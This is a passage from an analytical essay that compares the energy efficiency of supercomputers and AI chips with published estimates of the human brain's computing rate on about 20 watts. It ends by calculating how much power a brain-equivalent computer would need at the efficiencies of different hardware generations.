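JUPITER nearly matches Aurora's computing rate with two-fifths of the power. Fugaku uses as much power as El Capitan but computes at a quarter of the rate. Someone who knew only the computing rate of one of these machines could misjudge its power by a factor of four.

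The Green500 ranks the same 500 machines by energy efficiency. Its leader in June 2026 was KAIROS, a small French system that TOP500 lists at 73 billion operations per joule. KAIROS and JUPITER use the same Nvidia chips and the same type of cabinet, but JUPITER has 368 times as many cores, so comparing them is a good test of whether power rises in proportion to computing rate. JUPITER's efficiency is 14 percent lower, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.03.

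Even that may overstate the rise. The list also gives KAIROS a power of 46 kilowatts, which implies only 66 billion operations per joule. The same calculation for ROMEO-2025, another French machine of this design, gives 62 billion, slightly below JUPITER. So the exponent on HPL is hard to distinguish from 1 across machines that differ in size by a factor of several hundred.

### What moving data costs

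HPL results overstate how well a computer performs on other jobs, because the processors running HPL can use each number many times before fetching another from memory. Other jobs move much more data, and on a modern chip moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic.

Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published a comparison in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). The figures are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and are for chips with 7-nanometre transistors, the generation of Nvidia's A100.

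| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 0.21 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1.31 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits | 7.5 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from a larger memory on the same chip | 14 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory next to the chip | 250–450 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board | 1,300 pJ |

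A 64-bit read fetches four 16-bit numbers, so bringing one of them in from high-bandwidth memory takes 60 to 110 picojoules, roughly 300 to 500 times the energy of multiplying it. Longer wires have more capacitance to charge, and shrinking the transistors doesn't shorten the wires to the memory. Between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while a read from ordinary memory stayed at 1,300 picojoules.

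A second TOP500 test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), shows how much this can matter. It also solves equations, but it does only a few operations on each number it fetches. The TOP500 lists LineShine at 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, which is 1 percent of its HPL rate. El Capitan also reaches about 1 percent. Fugaku reaches 3.6 percent, so its HPCG rate is nearly three-quarters of LineShine's even though it is only a fifth as fast on HPL.

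If LineShine drew its full 42 megawatts in both tests, each useful operation took 19 picojoules in HPL and 1,900 in HPCG. The real gap is probably smaller, since arithmetic circuits use less power when idle. Still, a machine can use many times more energy per operation on one job than on another, so an estimate should use an efficiency measured on similar work.

Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy on both arithmetic and data movement. A third test, HPL-MxP, does much of the HPL calculation at lower precision and then corrects the answer. El Capitan is 9.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, and SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 AI chips, is 24.4 times as fast. LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast and drops to fourth place.

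### Communication, waiting and cooling

LineShine as a whole is less efficient than its processors' data sheet suggests. Its 13.8 million cores make up 45,360 processors, which would draw 31.3 megawatts at 690 watts each. If they drew that much during the test, the network, power conversion and everything else in the machine used the other 10.9 megawatts. The processors also reached only 80 percent of their peak rate. Together these losses reduce the efficiency from the data sheet's 87 billion operations per joule to 52 billion.

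Waiting is a larger problem in jobs where processors must keep exchanging results. Suppose a chip draws 30 percent of its full power while it waits. If it computes half the time, each operation takes 1.3 times as much energy as on a chip that is always busy. If it computes a tenth of the time, each operation takes 3.7 times as much.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its biggest model on 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips, each chip achieved 43 percent of its peak rate. On 16,384 chips, each achieved 41 percent. Meta had kept the amount of text in each training step constant, so each chip had less to do between exchanges of data. Doubling the number of chips raised the total computing rate by a factor of about 1.9. If each chip's power stayed the same, total power rose in proportion to the computing rate raised to an exponent of about 1.1, which is slightly worse than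 linear and far below cubic.

Cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Sharma uses a typical facility overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.5, which means between a sixth and a third of the electricity never reaches the computers. TOP500 power figures normally leave out the building's cooling plant, so with overhead in this range, LineShine's whole site would draw 51 to 63 megawatts. Unlike communication and waiting, cooling doesn't necessarily take a growing share as a machine gets bigger, because it multiplies the total by a roughly constant factor. Large sites often have lower overhead than small ones.

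### Why each AI chip now draws more power

Individual AI chips use much more power than they used to. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and the H100 at 700. Sharma gives about 1 kilowatt for the B200 and 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for its successor, the R200, which Nvidia uses in its Vera Rubin platform.

Much of the increase comes from more hardware working in parallel within each package. Each B200 already consists of two large pieces of silicon that work as one processor, so the amount of hardware in "one chip" varies. Memory accounts for some of the rest. The R200 can read about 22 trillion bytes per second, against 8 trillion for the B200. At the energies Jouppi and colleagues give for high-bandwidth memory, reading at those rates would take 250 to 450 watts on the B200 and 690 to 1,240 watts on the R200. Newer memory uses less energy per bit, so the true figures are probably lower.

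The estimate depends on whether the computing rate has grown faster than the power. Sharma concludes that the R200 isn't strictly more efficient per chip than the B200, because his table lists a peak of 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule for the R200 and 40 trillion for the B200. The B200 figure looks too high, because a 1-kilowatt chip would have to perform 40 × 10^15 operations per second to reach it, about twice the rate Nvidia advertises. Using Nvidia's rate for the B200, the R200 is roughly 10 to 50 percent more efficient, so most of its extra speed comes with extra power.

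These are also peak rates for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many multiplications by zero but the manufacturer still counts them. The peak for ordinary calculations is half as high. Sharma allows for such losses by assuming 10^12 FLOP per joule for real AI work in 2026, a quarter of the sparse 16-bit peak he lists for the B200. This assumption is reasonable, since it equals about half the chip's ordinary peak, not far above the share Meta achieved in training.

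### Work that cannot be split

Adding processors helps only with work they can do at the same time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this objection to parallel machines in 1967. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, then N processors speed up the whole job by a factor of:

**speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)**

If 5 percent of a job must run in sequence, a million processors finish it less than 20 times as fast as one. If they all draw full power throughout, the job uses about 50,000 times as much energy as it would on one processor. Even if only a millionth of the job is sequential, the speed-up is 500,000, and half the machine's capacity is wasted.

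John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people buy bigger computers to do bigger jobs, and that the parallel part of a job usually grows with its size while the sequential part stays about the same. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had sped up three scientific programs more than a thousandfold on 1,024 processors, using jobs that grew with the number of processors.

Both arguments apply to thinking machines. Running a thousand artificial scientists at human pace is a bigger job, which a designer can handle by building a thousand copies of the same hardware. Making one scientist think a thousand times faster means doing the same job in a thousandth of the time, so Amdahl's limit applies.

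The brain's work seems to divide well among processors, since its connections all operate at once and in slow steps. At 500 cycles per second, a computer imitating the brain at human pace would have 2 milliseconds to calculate each cycle and pass the results between its processors. A message takes roughly a microsecond to cross a large computer, so there is time to spare.

At a thousand times human pace, each cycle lasts 2 microseconds, barely enough for one or two exchanges of messages. At a million times human pace, it lasts 2 nanoseconds. Light travels 60 centimetres in that time, so the entire machine would have to be smaller than that, and the designer would have to remove all its heat from that small space.

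Adding processors doesn't help once message delays or sequential steps limit the speed. The designer can then pack the hardware more tightly or raise the clock speed, but raising the clock speed makes power rise steeply again. A mind running a thousand times faster therefore needs at least a thousand times the power, unless its hardware is also more efficient.

A version of this limit already applies to language models. Each token of a reply depends on the tokens before it, so a company that installs a thousand times as many chips can serve a thousand times as many people, but it can't produce a single reply a thousand times faster.

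## Estimating how much computing a human brain does on 20 watts

Physiologists know the brain's power consumption to within a few watts, but nobody can directly measure its computing rate. Published estimates range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second.

### Measuring the brain's power

The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen. It stores little of either, so the amount it takes from the blood closely tracks the energy it uses. To measure that amount, physiologists find how much the concentration of oxygen or glucose drops between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it, then multiply the drop by the blood flow.

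*Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of brain. At that rate, a 1,400-gram brain uses 49 millilitres a minute, almost a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest.

A mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules when it burns completely. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* lists the brain's consumption as 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen per minute for each 100 grams. For the whole brain, that is 434 micromoles of glucose a minute, which would give 20 watts if all of it burned completely. But burning each molecule of glucose takes six of oxygen, so there is only enough oxygen to burn 26 of the 31 micromoles, which gives 17 watts. The remaining glucose leaves the brain partly used or becomes raw material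 for other molecules.

To see which brain regions use the energy, researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose that cells take in but can't fully break down. It builds up where cells use the most glucose, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects it. Functional MRI responds to oxygen in the blood and doesn't measure power in watts.

Many popular figures come from rougher arithmetic. Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* takes a resting rate of 1,300 kilocalories a day, or 63 watts, and assigns a fifth of it to the brain, which gives 12.6 watts. That resting rate is low for an adult, and 1,700 kilocalories would give 16.5 watts. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* takes a fifth of a 100-watt body and gets 20 watts. A fifth of a 2,400-kilocalorie diet would be 23 watts, but this overstates the brain's share because some of that food fuels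 movement.

The 10-watt figure is sometimes an estimate of the power used for computing alone. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle started from a total of 25 watts and rounded it down to 10 because much of the energy does no useful computing. None of these choices changes an estimate by much more than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the computing rate.

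### How little hard thought adds

Concentrating hard raises the brain's energy use by about 5 percent, or one watt, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of scanning studies. The brain uses about 72,000 joules in an hour of rest, and an hour of hard thought adds about 3,600 joules, which is less than one kilocalorie.

Energy use varies more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering display. Other regions use less during demanding tasks, which offsets part of the increase. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) points out that 20 days of constant concentration would use only one extra day's worth of brain energy. Mental tiredness therefore doesn't mean the brain has run out of fuel.

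It makes sense to use the full 20 watts as the brain's power whether the person is doing calculus or watching television. A computer's power consumption, by contrast, can fall a long way when it is idle.

### What the energy pays for

A neuron keeps its inside about 60 millivolts below its surroundings by pumping charged atoms, called ions, across its membrane. Maintaining this resting potential takes energy even when the cell isn't firing. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down its output fibre, the axon. At each synapse the spike may release a chemical that changes the voltage of the next neuron. The pumps then have to move the ions back.

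Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated an energy budget for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which uses 44 percent of the brain's glucose. Experiments with a drug that stops the ion pumps showed that pumping takes about half the energy. Lennie calculated the energy needed to maintain resting potentials from the surface area of the cells and attributed the rest of the pumping energy to spikes. Jamadar and colleagues give a newer budget, with separate figures for grey matter, where most synapses are, and white matter, which is mainly long axons.

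| Use of energy | Cortex (Lennie) | Grey matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | White matter (Jamadar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 38% | 20% | 58% |
| Spikes, synapses and other signalling | about 14% | 70% | 18% |
| Upkeep of the cells | about 48% | 11% | 24% |

The two budgets differ widely in how much energy they assign to signalling, even though the cortex is mostly grey matter. Much of the difference comes from upkeep, which takes nearly half of the energy in Lennie's budget and a ninth in the newer one. More energy for signalling allows more spikes, so the choice of budget affects estimates of the computing rate.

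Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, instead separated the energy a neuron uses to compute, by combining its inputs, from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. In this draft, long-distance communication took more than 20 times as much energy as computation. In the version published in 2021, they lowered the power for computation to about 0.1 watts and raised the ratio to 35. Communication uses far more energy in both versions, but the ratio depends heavily on what is counted as computation and what as communication.

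Moving data uses most of the energy in chips too, so counting only 0.1 watts for the brain would bias the comparison against a computer whose wattage includes memory and wiring. The comparison should use the whole brain's 20 watts.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing rate is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, counting each arrival as one operation. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* multiplies 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and 100 firings a second to get 10^17, then reduces this to 10^16 because all three inputs are maximums. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses the same kind of product to measure communication. Carlsmith (2020) also uses this kind of product in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review written for Open Philanthropy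 with advice from more than 30 experts.

| Source | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Foresight Institute | 10^15 | 100 | 10^17, reduced to 10^16 |
| AI Impacts | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1–2 | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13 to 10^15 |

Most of the spread comes from the firing rate, which can be checked against the brain's energy budget. Lennie calculated that a spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that carries energy inside cells. About half of this ATP powers the spike's effects on the neurons that receive it. The energy left over for spikes supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even when Lennie stretched several assumptions so that each spike used less energy, the average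 reached only 0.94.

At 100 spikes per second, the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy, or about 700 watts. Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second is therefore too high to be an average. It is a maximum, which he derived in his 1999 book from the five milliseconds a synapse needs to reset.

Quanta Magazine gives an average rate of 4 spikes per second, which is also hard to reconcile with Lennie's budget. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain does. The discrepancy may arise partly because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones, so recordings overstate the average.

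Lennie's figures give a separate count for the cortex. With 19 billion neurons, 17,500 synapses per neuron and 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, about 5 × 10^13 spikes reach synapses every second. At least half have no effect because the synapse fails to release its neurotransmitter. This makes the lower estimates in the table more believable than the 10^16 often given in popular accounts.

Even a correct count of the signals arriving at synapses could overstate how many useful operations the brain performs. Nvidia's B200 chip has 208 billion transistors and a clock speed of nearly 2 gigahertz, which allows about 4 × 10^20 switchings per second, but it performs only about 2 × 10^15 ordinary 16-bit operations per second. Counting each possible switching as an operation would overestimate the chip's computing rate by a factor of more than 100,000. A synapse may do more than a transistor, but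 the same kind of error is possible with a brain.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

A different approach is to find a program that does the job of a small piece of the brain, then multiply by the size of the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed ten images a second and about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

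**10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second**

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. That is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

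The factor of 100,000 is doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but its area is about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain is about 3,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a factor of 1,000, since he counted 10^8 in the retina and 10^11 in the brain. The first correction would lower his estimate to about 3 × 10^12, and the second to 10^12.

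Moravec's figure for the retina itself may be too low. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to different lighting and anticipates where moving objects will be. Carlsmith's summary of his review, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes neural networks that predict the retina's output better than simpler models do. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on how one compares the retina with the brain, gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave these networks little weight because they may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

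Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

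Carlsmith tried the same approach with image recognition. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, as people can. To get a figure for the brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to be as good as a person, and he called these guesses "very made-up". In his high-end case, the work occupies 0.003 to 0.03 percent of the brain and the network needs 1,000 times as much computing, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

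Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of 10^16 calculations per second also came from scaling up from parts of the brain. One of his examples was a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. It used 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, which scales to 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Programs that imitated parts of the hearing system suggested 10^14. He chose 10^16 to be safe.

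### Starting from the energy of a nerve impulse

Merkle based his estimate on the brain's power consumption. Dividing that power by the energy each basic step takes gives the largest possible number of steps per second.

He took as his step the movement of a spike along one millimetre of axon. Many axons have an insulating coat with gaps about a millimetre apart, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges the membrane, which behaves like a capacitor. Merkle put the capacitance of a gap and the coated stretch beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage change at 0.11 volts:

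**½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules**

The same relation between capacitance, voltage and energy applies to a chip's wires. Ten watts would power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path to convert jumps into synapse operations. People recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses, and the signal travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so he counted each jump as one synapse operation. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

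The weak point in Merkle's estimate is the 10-watt figure, which is right only if moving spikes along axons takes all of the brain's useful energy. In Lennie's budget, spikes take 13 percent of the cortex's energy, and a third of that goes to axons. If the same share applied to the whole brain, axons would use less than one watt, and Merkle's limit would drop to about 2 × 10^14.

*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) describes a similar calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who allowed 10^-10 joules for each spike and 10^-14 joules for each signal crossing a synapse. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and 10^15 synapses each receive one signal a second, spikes and synapses use 10 watts each. The total matches the brain's 20 watts, but it should be lower, because the brain also needs energy for resting potentials and upkeep.

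### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts argues that communication is a better basis for comparing brains with computers, since both spend a lot of energy on it and spikes are easier to count than operations. It measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark. In the benchmark, a computer searches a large random network, and its score is the number of links it follows each second.

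If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer in 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13, which is within that range.

The comparison leaves out any processing inside a neuron and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a followed link. The benchmark's points also have about 32 links each, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400.

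AI Impacts also converted the TEPS score into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, which would give the brain between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The TEPS range is a useful count of the brain's messages, but converting it to FLOP/s adds little because the ratio reflects what supercomputer designers chose to build.

### Carlsmith's best guess

Carlsmith gave most weight to the signals between cells. He reasoned that a detail inside a neuron matters to thought only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest.

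He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. With 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving per second, that gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling when neurons fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, falls within the same range. He expected learning to fit within it too, because many learning processes are slow, but he was less sure of this. He thought other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, were unlikely to add much.

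He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent, partly because of physical limits on how much computing 20 watts can power.

Carlsmith's figure is the best available starting point because he compared several methods and used realistic firing rates, but it is still one person's judgement about unsettled science. The true requirement could be lower, because neurons are noisy and many seem to duplicate each other's work. It could be higher if the exact timing of spikes matters throughout the brain, or if the branches where a neuron receives signals do a lot of processing of their own.

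### Which biological details matter

The choice of neuron model can change the estimate a hundredfold or more. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich produces similar firing patterns with 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Researchers have also trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and using one such network for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

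Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates show how the requirement grows as a simulation includes more biology.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Spikes in a network of neurons | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| The cell's chemistry as well | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The highest figures are also the least certain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's last entry is more than 10^13 times as high.

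These figures are estimates of the computing needed to simulate the brain's physics on a digital computer. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would also take a supercomputer, though the calculator does only a few sums a second. The molecular figures would be relevant to a machine that does a brain's work only if thought depended on the behaviour of individual molecules, and there is little evidence that it does.

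Sandberg's 2016 paper also includes much lower estimates. Some researchers argue that only conscious thought matters, and it may handle 40 bits per second or less. In a simple neuron model, each spike destroys about one bit of information, which comes to 10^11 bits per second for the whole brain at one spike per neuron per second. Sandberg warned that picking an operation count and calculating the energy from it "will give you any answer you want".

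### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't settled the question. Sharma's 2026 paper on civilisation's computing capacity gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and uses 10^16 as a convenient unit. Sharma says that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 instead. The two figures differ tenfold because the papers rely on different older estimates, and neither has new evidence about the brain.

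*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) concludes that the computing needed to simulate a human brain depends on the neuron model used. A moderately detailed model, with five electrical compartments per cell, would need a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, according to the report.

Ma and Guo (2025) give the most unusual recent figure, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in ball-shaped clusters of neurons. They simulated small clusters, including one with five neurons that they ran 221,551 times, and found that slightly different starting conditions led to distinct patterns of firing. They derived the figure for the whole brain from their theory of how such clusters would work together.

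Ma and Guo support it by calculating that the brain would then be up to 79 percent as efficient as physics allows. That is more a reason to doubt it, because only about a fifth of the energy would be left for everything else, and resting potentials and upkeep take more than that in both published energy budgets.

### Whether a brain has a rate in FLOP/s

Some researchers object that it is a mistake to estimate the brain's computing speed in FLOP/s, because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. A neuron's output depends on the timing of its inputs and on the chemicals around it, and it can respond differently to the same input. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, which uses 12 watts for the brain, warns that FLOP/s may mismeasure what a nervous system does.

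Taken literally, the objection is right. A brain that runs on 20 watts and takes ten seconds to do a sum uses 200 joules per operation, three times as much as UNIVAC I. But this figure does not reflect the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith asks only how much computing would be enough, and compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. One can work out how many bricks would carry the same traffic, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

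This reply makes the figures usable, but it changes their meaning. The statement that the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s becomes a claim about a hypothetical computer and its software. Examining neurons alone can't confirm that claim, and an AI system that used 10^13 FLOP/s to do everything a person can do would show that 10^15 was more than necessary.

### Operations per joule

Dividing each rate by 20 watts gives the energy efficiency a digital computer would need to match the brain on the same power.

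| Basis | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's scaling from the retina | 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil's functional estimate, 2005 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil's simulation of every neuron and connection | 10^19 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's voltages and currents | 10^22 | 5 × 10^20 |

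Using a different wattage changes these numbers only slightly. *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen credited the brain with 10^16 synaptic events per second on 10 watts. That is 10^15 events per joule, twice the figure in the table for the same rate.

Sharma's figure for real AI work is 10^12 FLOP per joule. The brain is 5 times as efficient as that by Moravec's estimate (counting each of his instructions as one FLOP), 50 times by Carlsmith's, and 500 times by Kurzweil's functional estimate.

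## Calculating the power of the human-equivalent computer Kurzweil predicted

Kurzweil thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does. At the efficiency of a personal computer from around 2000, a machine that fast would have drawn a gigawatt. By a cautious estimate of the efficiency of 2026 AI chips, it would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as five kettles.

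### Dividing the rate by the efficiency

The calculation needs only a computing rate and an efficiency. A personal computer of around 2000 did roughly 10^9 calculations per second on 100 watts, or 10^7 per joule. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005, did about 2 × 10^8 per joule. For 2015, Sandberg cites Nvidia's Titan X graphics card, which did 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 250 watts, or 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. The table has two columns for 2026 because supercomputers and AI chips now differ so much in efficiency. Sharma lists El Capitan at 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule and assumes 10^12 for real workloads on AI chips.

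| Operations per second | PC, about 2000 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Titan X, 2015 | El Capitan, 2026 | AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 100 MW | 5 MW | 40 kW | 17 kW | 1 kW |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, brain function) | 1 GW | 50 MW | 400 kW | 170 kW | 10 kW |
| 10^18 (spiking network) | 100 GW | 5 GW | 40 MW | 17 MW | 1 MW |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil, every neuron and connection) | 1,000 GW | 50 GW | 400 MW | 170 MW | 10 MW |
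| 10^22 (voltages and ion currents) | 1,000,000 GW | 50,000 GW | 400 GW | 170 GW | 10 GW |

Facility overhead would add another 20 to 50 percent to every column except the last, because Sharma's 10^12 already includes cooling. He divides by overhead again when he estimates the world's AI computing, so that estimate counts cooling twice. Kurzweil's older brain figure of 2 × 10^16, which he also used in Edge's *The Singularity*, would double every value in the second row.

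Popular accounts often use the 10^18 row. IFLScience quotes Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who says the brain performs 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts. El Capitan would need 17 megawatts to match it, which makes the brain 850,000 times as efficient.

Japan's K computer provides a check on the table's 10^16 row. In 2011 it became the first computer to pass 10^16 FLOP/s on the HPL test, and it drew 12.7 megawatts. That falls between the table's entries for 2005 and 2015, as expected for a 2011 machine. Kurzweil's prediction that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010 was nearly right.

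*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, by Kurzweil's calculations, the hardware to simulate the brain already exists. This is true of his estimate of 10^16 calculations per second. For his estimate of 10^19, it depends on the precision of the numbers used. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, reaches only 2.2 × 10^18 with 64-bit numbers, but El Capitan passes 10^19 on HPL-MxP, a test that allows shorter numbers.

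Ten of the table's 25 entries are a gigawatt or more. Seven of these assume hardware from 2000 or 2005, and the other three assume 10^22 operations per second. A machine made of 2026 AI chips would need a gigawatt only if it had to perform 10^21 operations per second, 100,000 times Kurzweil's figure of 10^16. A gigawatt estimate made in 2000 for 10^16 operations per second would apply to a machine due in the 2020s only if chips had stopped improving, but Kurzweil's forecast depended on chips improving quickly.

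### Published estimates in megawatts and gigawatts

The best-known gigawatt estimate made in response to Kurzweil's 2005 book is for memory rather than computing rate. In *Computers vs. Brains*, a 2009 New York Times column, the neuroscientists Sandra Aamodt and Sam Wang wrote that by 2025 the memory of an artificial brain would use nearly a gigawatt, as much as all of Washington, D.C.

They assumed one byte of memory per synapse. With about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre and a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, that comes to 10^15 bytes, or a petabyte. They did not show how they calculated the power, but a gigawatt divided among a million gigabytes is 1,000 watts per gigabyte. By their own account, a typical laptop of the time used about 25 watts, and it usually had at least two gigabytes of memory.

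A desktop hard disk in 2009 held a terabyte and used less than 10 watts, so a thousand of them could have stored the petabyte using less than 10 kilowatts. Memory chips are faster but used roughly a watt per gigabyte, or about a megawatt for the petabyte. Aamodt and Wang based their warning on the rise in power per chip since 1985, but power per byte had fallen because each chip's capacity had grown much faster than its power use.

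Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's working memory was 10^13 bits, an 800th of theirs. Two of those hard disks would have held that much. He also considered power, and in 2005 he expected designers to keep heat down by using many slower processors in parallel.

An estimate from the same year was a hundred times lower. Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009) reports that Kwabena Boahen estimated a robot with a processor as smart as the human brain would need at least 10 megawatts. At his rate of 10^16 synaptic events per second, that implies 10^9 operations per joule. The most efficient supercomputers of 2009 did about 7 × 10^8. His figure is therefore close to the power obtained by dividing Kurzweil's rate by the efficiency of those supercomputers.

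*Big data and the SP theory of intelligence* (2013) quotes a vaguer estimate from IBM's book *Smart Machines*, that a conventional computer with "comparable cognitive capacity" to the brain would need gigawatts of power and fill a football field. The passage doesn't give a computing rate. The fastest supercomputer of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, did about 1.9 × 10^9 operations per joule. At that efficiency, even one gigawatt would have powered 2 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 200 times what Kurzweil thought enough and closer to the requirement for simulating the brain's spikes.

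Hein and Baxter (2018) gave the widest range in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*. They took the brain's rate to be 10^20 FLOP/s and estimated that a computer of equal speed would need between 1 megawatt and 100 gigawatts. The upper figure implies an efficiency of 10^9 operations per joule, a twenty-fifth of what the Titan X had achieved three years earlier. At the Titan X's efficiency, the computer would need 4 gigawatts.

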